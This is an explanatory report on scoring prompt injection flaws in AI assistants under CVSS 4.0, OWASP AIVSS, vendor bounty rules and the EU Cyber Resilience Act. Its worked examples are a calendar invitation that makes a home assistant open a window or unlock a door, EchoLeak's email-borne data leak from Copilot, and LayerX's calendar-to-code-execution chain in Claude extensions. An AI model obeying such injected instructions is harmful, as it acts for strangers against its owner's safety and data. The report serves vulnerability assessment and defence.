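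The **Attack Vector** is Network because a stranger can send the invitation from anywhere. FIRST uses Local for some attacks in which a victim opens a malicious document, so an instruction in a file that the owner saves and opens might count as Local too. An invitation that the assistant fetches from an online calendar is closer to a malicious web page.

**Attack Complexity is Low.** Training a model to resist injections doesn't count as a built-in security mechanism, because FIRST describes mechanisms that always stop an attacker who does nothing to overcome them, and models sometimes follow even a plain injected instruction. FIRST also excludes the number of attempts from this metric.

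**Attack Requirements: None.** This is the hardest value to choose. None is right if some wording of the injection works most of the time, because an attacker with perfect knowledge would use the most effective wording. If even the best wording usually fails, the assessor should choose Present. FIRST's examples of Present include a race condition, a flaw that works only if two events happen to coincide, so an attacker may have to try several times. An injection that works 1% of the time even with the best wording is similar.

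**Privileges Required** is None because the attacker needs the owner's email address but no account in the home. A former housemate who renames a lamp through the device account would need Low privileges.

**User Interaction** is Passive because the owner only asks about the week and says "thanks". Passive covers ordinary, involuntary involvement, such as visiting a web page that somebody has tampered with. Active requires a specific, conscious interaction with the attacker's material, and FIRST's examples include accepting a security warning. The Gemini attack needed a particular kind of reply, but the user didn't know that the reply would trigger anything.

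**The impact on the vulnerable system is Low for integrity and None for confidentiality and availability.** The attacker's instruction changes what the assistant does in one conversation but leaves the assistant otherwise intact. An assessor who considers control over the assistant's actions a complete loss of protection would choose High for integrity.

**The subsequent systems score High for integrity and None for confidentiality and availability.** Integrity is High because the attacker controls whether the window stays shut, which is its only protective function. Low would be reasonable for the lamp. Confidentiality is None because no system has leaked information, although somebody could look through the open window. Availability is None because the motor still works.

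CVSS records these choices in a string called a vector:

`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:H/SA:N`

In the last six items, V stands for the vulnerable system, S for subsequent systems, and the second letter for confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### From the vector to 6.3

Version 4.0 has no simple formula. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of similar severity, and experts ranked the sets by comparing them. Each set has a six-digit code, and 0 is the most severe level for each digit. The window's code is 102101.

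| Digit | What it covers | Level for the window |
|---|---|---|
| First | Attack vector, privileges, user interaction | 1 |
| Second | Attack complexity and requirements | 0 |
| Third | Damage to the vulnerable system | 2 |
| Fourth | Damage to subsequent systems | 1 |
| Fifth | Known exploitation | 0 |
| Sixth | Importance of what the vulnerable system loses | 1 |

The fifth digit is 0 because CVSS assumes the worst when nobody supplies threat information.

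The lookup table, of which Debian's *constants4.py* contains a copy, gives 6.5 for this code. That is the score of the most severe vector in the set. The window attack is slightly less severe, because it damages only the integrity of subsequent systems, so its score is a little lower. Code published by FIRST and Red Hat (2023) sets out the calculation:

1. Making the fourth digit one level less severe gives code 102201, which scores 5.3. The difference is 1.2.
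2. The window attack is four-fifths of the way through its level for subsequent damage, and 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96.
3. Three other digits also have a less severe neighbour in the table, but on those the window attack is already at the top of its level, so each contributes 0.
4. The average of the four contributions is 0.96/4 = 0.24, and 6.5 − 0.24 = 6.26, which rounds to 6.3.

Readers can check any vector in the National Vulnerability Database's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*.

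### Adding physical injury

SecurityWeek quoted FIRST as calling the safety metrics in CVSS 4.0 a key enhancement for industrial and connected devices. The two metrics are easy to confuse.

The supplemental Safety metric lets a manufacturer note that a flaw could injure someone. Adding "S:P", for Present, to the vector leaves the window's score at 6.3. The environmental version replaces the integrity or availability rating for subsequent systems with the value Safety, which ranks above High. Adding "MSI:S" to the window's vector changes the code to 102001, for which the table gives 8.3, and the same calculation lowers that to 7.9.

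FIRST allows the Safety value when exploitation could predictably cause at least a major injury, which corresponds to "marginal" or worse in the IEC 61508 categories. The heater is the easiest case. Injury is predictable for the person who cannot leave their bed, so the score is 7.9. The score stays at 6.3 for the healthy adult. It also stays at 6.3 for the empty home, because Safety, like ISO 26262, does not cover property.

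The case for applying Safety to the window is less clear. An intruder might attack the owner, but the house might be empty, and FIRST also asks assessors to count only impacts they are confident the attacker can achieve. Safety is easier to justify for an upstairs window in a small child's bedroom, where a fall could be fatal. An assessor who applies Safety to the window should name the injury they have in mind.

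The special value has the same effect whether the expected harm is one broken leg or several deaths. A larger problem is that few people will use it, because FIRST leaves environmental metrics to the user of a product, and households don't have security analysts. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes base scores without environmental ones, so a score looked up there leaves out injury. Manufacturers of home assistants could fix this by publishing two scores, one for an ordinary home and one for a home where somebody could be hurt. They could distinguish the two with FIRST's labels, which are CVSS-B for a base score and CVSS-BE for one that includes environmental metrics.

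### How far the contested choices move the score

Each row of the table changes one decision about the window and leaves the rest alone.

| Decision | Without Safety | With Safety |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Attack Requirements: Present | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| User Interaction: Active | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Integrity of the assistant: High | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Integrity of the window: Low | 5.3 | 7.9 |
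| Window treated as part of the assistant | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Exploit Maturity: Proof-of-Concept | 5.1 | 6.8 |

The choice between passive and active user interaction is the most open to argument, but it barely changes the score. The rating for the assistant's integrity matters much more. Changing it from Low to High adds two points, although changing it to None would leave the score at 6.3. Low is still better than None because FIRST's wording ties the Safety value to flaws that affect the vulnerable system's own integrity or availability.

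Attack Requirements is the only base metric that could reflect how often a prompt injection succeeds, and it has just two values. A developer who cut the attack success rate from 50% to 1% might lower the score by 1.4 points. A further cut from 1% to 0.01% would not change the score.

The last row applies if the assessor counts the Gemini researchers' published demonstrations as a public proof of concept and knows of no real attacks. The assessor has to keep checking for attacks, because one reported attempt would return the score to 6.3.

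Requiring the owner to accept a confirmation prompt also has little effect on the score. User Interaction becomes Active and the score falls from 6.3 to 6.1, whether the prompt identifies the window or is just "Shall I continue?" A PIN can count as a secret that the attacker must obtain for each target, which also makes Attack Complexity High. The score is then 4.6, or 6.6 with Safety.

### What AIVSS adds

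OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, runs the AIVSS project. Ken Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) introduced the current draft on 19 March 2026. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) said to expect version 1.0 in 2026, but that version does not appear to be out yet. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* still refers to v0.8.

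AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw worse. For example, a database flaw in a passive reporting tool might expose records, but an agent with the same flaw could also read them and email them to a competitor. The assessor scores ten "amplification factors" as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column applies OWASP's rubric to the example household before it has any confirmation step.

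| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only where little is at stake | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes, within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 1 |
| Natural language | Structured input only | Answers questions but doesn't trigger actions | Directly drives actions | 1 |
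| Context | Uses none | Narrow signals, such as location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Fixed rules | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, such as by tool | Takes on roles freely | 0.5 |
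| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known partners | Complex orchestration | 1 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can alter tools or write and run code | 0 |

The total is 7.5, but several scores are debatable. The household has few tools, but one is a door lock with no limits on its use, so a tool score of 1 seems fairer than 0.5. The persistence score is based on the assistant having long-term memory, as Gemini does.

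Two formulas turn the total into a score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift adds part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default on the sound argument that a prompt injection is often plain language anyone can copy, so turning a demonstration into an attack takes little work. CVSS, by contrast, takes 1.2 points off the window's score because no attack has been reported.

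The mitigation factor is 1 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. Defences count as strong only if they are validated, work consistently in real conditions and, where applicable, block the action when the check fails. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report results.

The severity bands match those of CVSS: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0.

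### OWASP's own scores

OWASP scores ten examples, all without mitigations. In the tool misuse example, an attacker injects instructions into an agent that is open to outsiders and can write and run code on a company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, the factors total 9, and the AIVSS score is 9.9. The agent's abilities add little because the CVSS score is already close to the maximum of 10.

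The example for insecure interaction with critical systems is closer to the case of a home assistant, because the damage is physical. Malware on a maintenance laptop sends false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water and starts decontamination. The flaw scores 6.9 under CVSS, partly because the attacker needs a highly trusted device on the local network. The AIVSS factors total 7.5 and raise the score to 9.2.

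The CVSS vector in that example doesn't account for harm to the residents. It records damage to the plant but none to subsequent systems, and it doesn't use the Safety value. If the incident could predictably cause major injuries, adding the Safety value would raise the CVSS score to 9.2, even without AIVSS. OWASP says only that the input to its formula is the flaw's CVSS v4.0 score, but all ten examples use base vectors, which cannot include Safety, so an assessor who follows them will leave out physical injury.

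Another OWASP example gets User Interaction wrong. An attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal by talking to it, and OWASP rates the interaction Active because the attacker has to hold a dialogue. But FIRST counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. If nobody else takes part, the correct value is None, which raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6. Most of the corrected AIVSS score comes from the technical flaw, although OWASP presents this as one of two cases in which the agent's abilities are the main source of risk.

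### The household's score

The window's CVSS score of 6.3 is 3.7 below the maximum of 10. The uplift is 3.7 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.69, which brings the total to 8.99. This rounds to 9.0, the bottom of the critical band. If the assessor gave the household's tools 0.5 instead of 1, the score would be 8.8, which is rated high. With the tools at 1, starting from the CVSS score that includes Safety, 7.9, gives 9.4.

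With these factors, the score of every flaw in the household moves about 73% of the way from its CVSS value to 10. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1, the lowest above zero, would get 7.3 and count as high. The lamp's score rises from 5.3 to 8.7, 0.3 below the window's score. These scores would do little to help an owner decide whether to disconnect the lamp or the lock.

The same compression appears in OWASP's examples. The examples' CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into all four severity bands, while their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. OWASP advises organisations to use the AIVSS ranking to decide what to fix first, but a ranking is much less useful for this when nearly every flaw is at the top.

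The non-determinism factor can also give a lower score to a model that is more vulnerable to prompt injection. It measures how much an agent's behaviour varies when the input stays the same, and a model that obeyed every injected instruction would vary less than one that obeyed 1% of them. The factor is useful to an operator who wants predictable software, but it should not replace an attack success rate.

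### Adding a confirmation step

A confirmation step can lower an AIVSS score in two ways. The Autonomy factor depends on whether the agent can act without a person's approval, and the mitigation factor depends on how good the defences are. In the table, the middle column counts confirmation only as a mitigation. The next column also lowers Autonomy to 0.5, assuming the lamp can still act without approval. The last column starts from the CVSS score with Safety and counts confirmation once.

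| Confirmation step | Mitigation factor | Credited once | Credited twice | With Safety, credited once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.0 | Does not apply | 9.4 |
| "Yes" in the conversation | 1 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| System dialog | 0.83 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Separate keypad | 0.67 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

Crediting the confirmation step twice, in both Autonomy and the mitigation factor, is a flaw in the method, but it changes the score by only 0.1 or 0.2 points here. It matters most in the second row, where a "yes" that an attacker could easily obtain lowers the household's rating from critical to high. The Autonomy rubric doesn't cover whether the person understood the request. It is better to score Autonomy as if there were no confirmation step and give credit only through the mitigation factor, which at least depends on evidence. An assessor should also leave User Interaction as Passive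 in the CVSS vector, or the same prompt will count a third time.

Autonomy also overlaps with other parts of the score. An agent gets the highest Context score if broad signals drive its "autonomous decisions". The reach of the agent's tools counts twice too, because OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach when they rate subsequent damage in CVSS, and then to score Tools separately.

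The mitigation factor affects the score far more than any of these overlaps. Because it multiplies the whole score, a flaw with strong mitigations cannot score above 6.7, which is medium, and one with partial mitigations cannot be critical. OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor to which the agent's abilities add risk, but the household with a keypad gets 6.0, less than its CVSS score of 6.3. That result depends on counting the keypad as a strong mitigation. If nobody has tested it against attackers, it should count as partial at best, which gives 7.5.

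### Arithmetic on rankings

The scores in both systems are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring how far apart they are. OWASP warns that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells users not to average scores across flaws and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical.

That is good advice, but the AIVSS formula doesn't follow it. The formula averages ten ordinal ratings, which assumes that memory within a session adds exactly half as much risk as long-term memory, and that long-term memory matters exactly as much as control over a door lock. It also subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and treats the gap as a measured quantity, although CVSS scores come from experts' rankings. OWASP therefore claims too much when it says the decimals reflect the "mathematical rigour" of the calculation.

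Reading only the severity bands doesn't solve the problem, because half a point on one factor decides whether the household is rated high or critical. An assessor can repeat the calculation with other plausible scores and report the range. If tools and persistence are each 0.5, the window scores 8.6. If they stay at 1, and context and opacity also rise to 1, it scores 9.4. The assessor can then report the window's severity as "high to critical".

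Another solution is to avoid arithmetic. *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, turns the CVSS code into a decision table that gives a severity band without a numerical score. OWASP is also drafting a decision-tree method to accompany AIVSS, in which the answers to a series of questions determine what to fix. For a household, such a tree could include an early question about whether the device can injure someone, so that low scores on other factors could not hide that risk.

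### What each system captures

| Driver of severity | CVSS v4.0 | AIVSS v0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outsiders | Captured through Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction | Taken from CVSS, with no factor for who can write to the assistant |
| Attack success rate | Only as a choice between two values of Attack Requirements | Taken from CVSS; non-determinism measures variation, not success |
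| Physical harm | Control of the device counts in the base score, but injury counts only if the user adds the Safety value | Taken from CVSS; the published examples leave out injury |
| Persistence | Not scored | One factor of ten, worth up to 0.36 points for the window |
| Confirmation | A prompt lowers the window's score by 0.2, regardless of its quality | Captured through the mitigation factor, and again through Autonomy |
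| Number of victims | Not scored, though a supplemental metric records whether attackers can automate the attack | Not scored |

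## Why the same flaw receives different ratings

A researcher who found a way to open the household's window with an invitation would normally report it to the assistant's maker. The maker would rate the flaw by its own rules to decide how urgently to fix it and perhaps how much to pay the researcher. Companies use different rules, and the public scores that sometimes follow also differ. Ratings often differ because of only one or two inputs, such as whether a user who asks the assistant a question counts as taking part in the attack.

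### Rules at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google launched a reward programme for flaws in its AI products on 6 October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) said in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that the programme would put all of Google's AI rules and rewards in one place. Its most serious category is "rogue actions", which TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes as attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that one of Google's examples is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

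At launch, a report of a rogue action earned up to $20,000 for a flagship product, such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for a standard one, such as the programming agent Jules. Reports of sensitive data theft earned up to $15,000 for either type of product. Bonuses for a novel or well-written report could raise the top payment to $30,000. These amounts are a poor guide to severity because they depend partly on which product the researcher attacked, while a door unlocked by an attacker is just as dangerous whichever product sent the command.

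Press reports disagree about whether the programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* said it does not. But heise online's *Google* reported that injections qualify if the victim cannot see them and they change the victim's account or a linked product. The door example supports heise online's account. Google probably meant to exclude injections that change only what the model says, since it wants people to report content problems through the product's feedback button.

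Microsoft's rating depends on whether the victim has to interact with the attack. Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its existing severity rules in August of that year, partly to give outside researchers and its own engineers shared terms for discussing them. The company rates a prompt injection as Critical if it can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf without any user interaction, and as Important, one level lower, if the victim has to click at least once. The same two ratings apply to altered images and other inputs that mislead a model, so the rule would also cover the printed signs and hidden audio described earlier.

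That rule is hard to apply to the window attack. The owner clicks on nothing suspicious, but does ask about the week's events and say "thanks". Nassi and colleagues called this half a click, and Microsoft has no rating between zero clicks and one. If the assistant asked the owner to confirm the action, approving it would clearly be an interaction, and the rating would be Important however vague the request for approval. Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, so its staff have some room to treat clear and vague requests differently.

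OpenAI's safety reward programme, launched on 25 March, accepts third-party injections that make an agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, but only if the result is reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This saves OpenAI from investigating attacks that worked once by luck, but the threshold is much too high as a measure of danger. If 10,000 home assistants read a message that made them open a window 40% of the time, about 4,000 windows would open, and the attack would still not qualify.

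A researcher also needs many attempts to show that an attack meets the threshold. Five successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

The table applies the three companies' rules to the example household, as if each company had made the household's assistant. The entries are judgments, because none of the companies has rated this household.

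| Result of the injection | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked | Most serious category | Critical or Important, depending on clicks | Accepted if it works at least half the time |
| Lamp switched on | Most serious category only if it clearly affects security | Same as the door, if it counts as a privileged action | Probably rejected as harmless |
| Private emails sent to the attacker | Data theft, a lower maximum reward than the door | Same as the door | Accepted if it works at least half the time |
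| Rude answer | Not eligible | Assessed separately as a content problem | Not eligible |

Google and OpenAI both ask whether the action matters, so they can treat the lamp and the lock differently. Microsoft's rule distinguishes them only if Microsoft's staff decide that switching on a lamp is not privileged. None of the three rules mentions bodily injury. Turning up a heater until it overheats a person who cannot leave their bed is plainly a "harmful action" in OpenAI's terms, but an assessor at Google would have to argue that it affects security.

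### EchoLeak: 9.3 or 7.5

EchoLeak is a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. The attack starts with an email that nobody needs to open. According to a social media post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, when an employee asks Copilot a routine question, the software adds the email to the model's context. Copilot can then disclose information to the attacker. The title is the flaw's entry number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list of known software flaws.

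Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), according to the record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and the US National Vulnerability Database most likely scored it 7.5 (high). Intruder shows the 7.5 and labels it "Primary", as the database normally labels its own scores. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) instead attributes the 9.3 to the database and lists no other source. But CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* shows one critical and one high score from two different sources, which fits Microsoft giving the 9.3 and the database giving the 7.5.

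Both scores use CVSS version 3.1, but their vectors differ on two metrics, Scope and Integrity. Scope is a yes-or-no metric that records whether the damage reaches beyond the part of the system responsible for the flaw. (Version 4.0 replaced it with the separate ratings for subsequent systems.) The table shows how the score depends on both metrics.

| | No loss of integrity | Low loss of integrity |
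|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (the database) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Neither choice alone makes the flaw critical. A vector does not record an assessor's reasons, but two careful people could disagree. The scope changes if Copilot and the mailbox it searches are separate systems with their own access rules, because the flaw then crosses a boundary, but not if they form a single Microsoft 365 service. This is the same problem as deciding whether the household's window belongs to the assistant. On integrity, Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's behaviour, while the database's assessor may have counted only damage to stored data, of which there was none.

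Both vectors list user interaction as "None", which is also debatable because somebody has to ask Copilot a question. The only other option in version 3.1 is "Required", which would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2 and the database's from 7.5 to 6.5, moving each down one severity band. Comparing only the published scores would not reveal this, because both organisations made the same choice.

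The US cybersecurity agency CISA also assessed EchoLeak but gave no numerical score. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records CISA's decision of 14 June 2025 that attackers could automate the attack, that its technical impact was "total", and that there was no known exploitation. Some of this information is now out of date. CVEFeed now lists six public exploits on GitHub, but Microsoft's vector still listed exploit code as "unproven" in February 2026. Adjusting for unproven exploit code and an available fix lowers Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.1. With "proof of concept" instead, the adjusted score would be 8.4. This update matters less than the choices about scope and integrity, but it is much easier to get right.

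### One flaw, four numbers and a word

Another Copilot flaw shows how a company's own rating can differ from the CVSS score even when nobody has made a mistake. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) describes an information leak in Copilot's chat feature. Microsoft gave the flaw its highest rating, Critical, but the CVSS score was 7.5, which is in the high band. An attacker could use the flaw to steal information without user interaction, which is consistent with a Critical rating. The CVSS score is lower because the flaw affected confidentiality but not integrity or availability.

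The same page also lists a 0.7% probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, as of August 2026, a figure from EPSS, a forecasting system run by FIRST. A low EPSS figure does not contradict a critical rating, because EPSS estimates how likely people are to exploit a flaw, not how much harm would result. Both matter to an owner, but a manufacturer deciding how carefully to design a door lock should give more weight to the harm, because the lock will stay on the door for years and the forecast covers only the next month.

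The page does seem to contain a mistake elsewhere. The vector lists no loss of integrity, but the metrics below it list a low loss. The page also gives an adjusted score of 7.1, which follows from a base score of 8.2, not 7.5. With the vector as printed, the adjusted score should be 6.5. The page most likely combines two versions of the same record. Before treating two scores as a disagreement between experts, an assessor should therefore recalculate each one from its vector, which takes a minute with an online calculator.

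### The Claude extension flaw: 10.0 or nothing to fix

In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Anthropic's Claude to other software on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that starts with a stranger's instruction in a Google Calendar event. When the user then makes a vague request, such as "take care of it", Claude reads the event and passes the instruction to an extension that can run programs, so the attacker's code runs on the computer. This closely resembles the window attack, with the extension in place of the home agent.

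LayerX gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and said it affected more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix it. A security advisory, *Claude Desktop Extensions Zero-Click RCE* (2026), says more mildly that Anthropic acknowledged the findings without giving a date for a fix and, by LayerX's account, considered the cause architectural rather than a bug in one place.

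LayerX and Anthropic could agree on every step of the attack and still disagree about what to rate. LayerX rated the whole chain, from the calendar event to the running code. If the cause is architectural, each extension may be working as designed, and the danger comes from using a calendar extension and a program-running extension together. Similarly, the code of Hardy's compiler was correct until somebody gave it an extra permission. However, the cause of a flaw doesn't change what an attacker can do with it, so Anthropic's argument is relevant to who should fix the problem and how, but isn't a reason for a lower severity score.

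They may also disagree about a fact. According to Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, the extensions are marketed as sandboxed, meaning the computer restricts what they can reach. LayerX says they run without a sandbox and with full system privileges. Briefly also quotes a critic who accepts that the extensions may run in a container but considers it much weaker than a real sandbox. An independent tester could resolve this by checking which files and programs a compromised extension can reach.

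The answer would greatly affect the score. The table gives CVSS 3.1 scores on the assumption that an effective sandbox would confine the damage to the extension and limit it to minor leaks and changes.

| Assumptions about the attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Full access to the computer, no user interaction | 10.0 |
| Full access to the computer, user makes a request | 9.6 |
| Effective sandbox, user makes a request | 5.4 |

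LayerX's score is slightly too high even if the company is right about the sandbox. The attack works only after the user types something, and version 3.1 caps flaws that require user interaction at 9.6. LayerX's description of the flaw as "zero-click" has the same weakness as Microsoft's zero for EchoLeak. A score of 9.6 is still critical, so this correction matters much less than whether LayerX is right about the sandbox.

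Anthropic might also object that few people install both kinds of extension. That would be a reasonable point about risk, but it would not lower the CVSS base score, because raters assume the configuration that the attack needs. The flaw matters only to people who have a program-running extension, and they face its full severity.

The same argument could easily arise in a home where one company's assistant is connected to a second company's calendar and a third company's door lock. If an invitation unlocks the door, each company can truthfully say that its own product followed the instructions it received. The owner should rate the combination, as LayerX did, and disconnect the lock if nobody accepts responsibility for a fix.

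### Why many flaws have no public score

The Claude extension flaw has no CVE number, and researchers at LayerX, a company that sells security products, gave it the score of 10 themselves, according to BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions vulnerability exposes users to zero-click RCE*. Without a CVE number, the flaw has no entry in the National Vulnerability Database, so nobody there will check the score, and readers have only LayerX's figure.

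Companies have less reason to publish a score when they fix a flaw on their own servers. CVE entries developed largely as a way to tell people which software to update, and users of a cloud assistant have nothing to update. Microsoft still published an entry for EchoLeak. It has a tag for services that run only on the provider's computers and gives no version number for the affected product. CVEFeed nevertheless advises readers to install the latest version of Copilot and apply patches promptly, which is standard advice for ordinary software but of little use here.

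Some reports also fall outside the usual definition of a security vulnerability. OpenAI created its safety programme partly to accept such reports. Google long made a similar distinction. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports before the 2025 programme, say that a vulnerability requires a fix, whereas an "abuse risk" often comes with a useful feature that should be protected rather than removed. Reading invitations from strangers is one such feature. If a company treats an injection as an abuse risk, it may pay the researcher and improve its filters without publishing a severity score.

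Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will start automatically publishing reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000. Each report will become public once 30 days have passed since the fix and a week since the reward. The policy covers Google's main reward programme, and the announcement does not mention the AI programme. The policy also excludes some reports from special events. That exclusion could matter, because Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a single AI event in Tokyo that led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards.

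A published report may not include a CVSS score, but it would let outsiders calculate one. For a home assistant, they would need to know what the attacker sent, what the user did, which device acted and how often the attack worked. A manufacturer could publish those facts without revealing the wording of the injection.

### Product classes under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) classifies products rather than flaws. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, including the manufacturer's cloud services that a product needs to work. Most products belong to a default category, and their manufacturers can check compliance themselves. The Act lists some others as "important", in two classes, and a smaller group as "critical".

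General-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes are in Class I of the important products. So are smart-home products with security functions, such as door locks, cameras, baby monitors and alarms. Manufacturers can assess Class I products themselves only if they follow recognised standards or certification schemes that cover the requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the products.

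Most of the Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must assess their products' security risks, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. The duty to report attacks started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

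Only exploitation by a malicious actor triggers this duty. The Gemini researchers attacked their own appliances, so a demonstration like theirs would not require a report, even if an assessor rated it critical. If a burglar used an invitation to open even one window in someone's home, the manufacturer would have to report it once it had reliable evidence.

A product's legal class depends on its main function, so flaws don't change it. A door lock is an important product even if it has no flaws, and an ordinary connected heater falls into the default category even if it heats the bedroom of someone who cannot leave their bed. A buyer can use the class to find out which checks the law requires before sale, but not how easily a stranger's invitation could operate the device.
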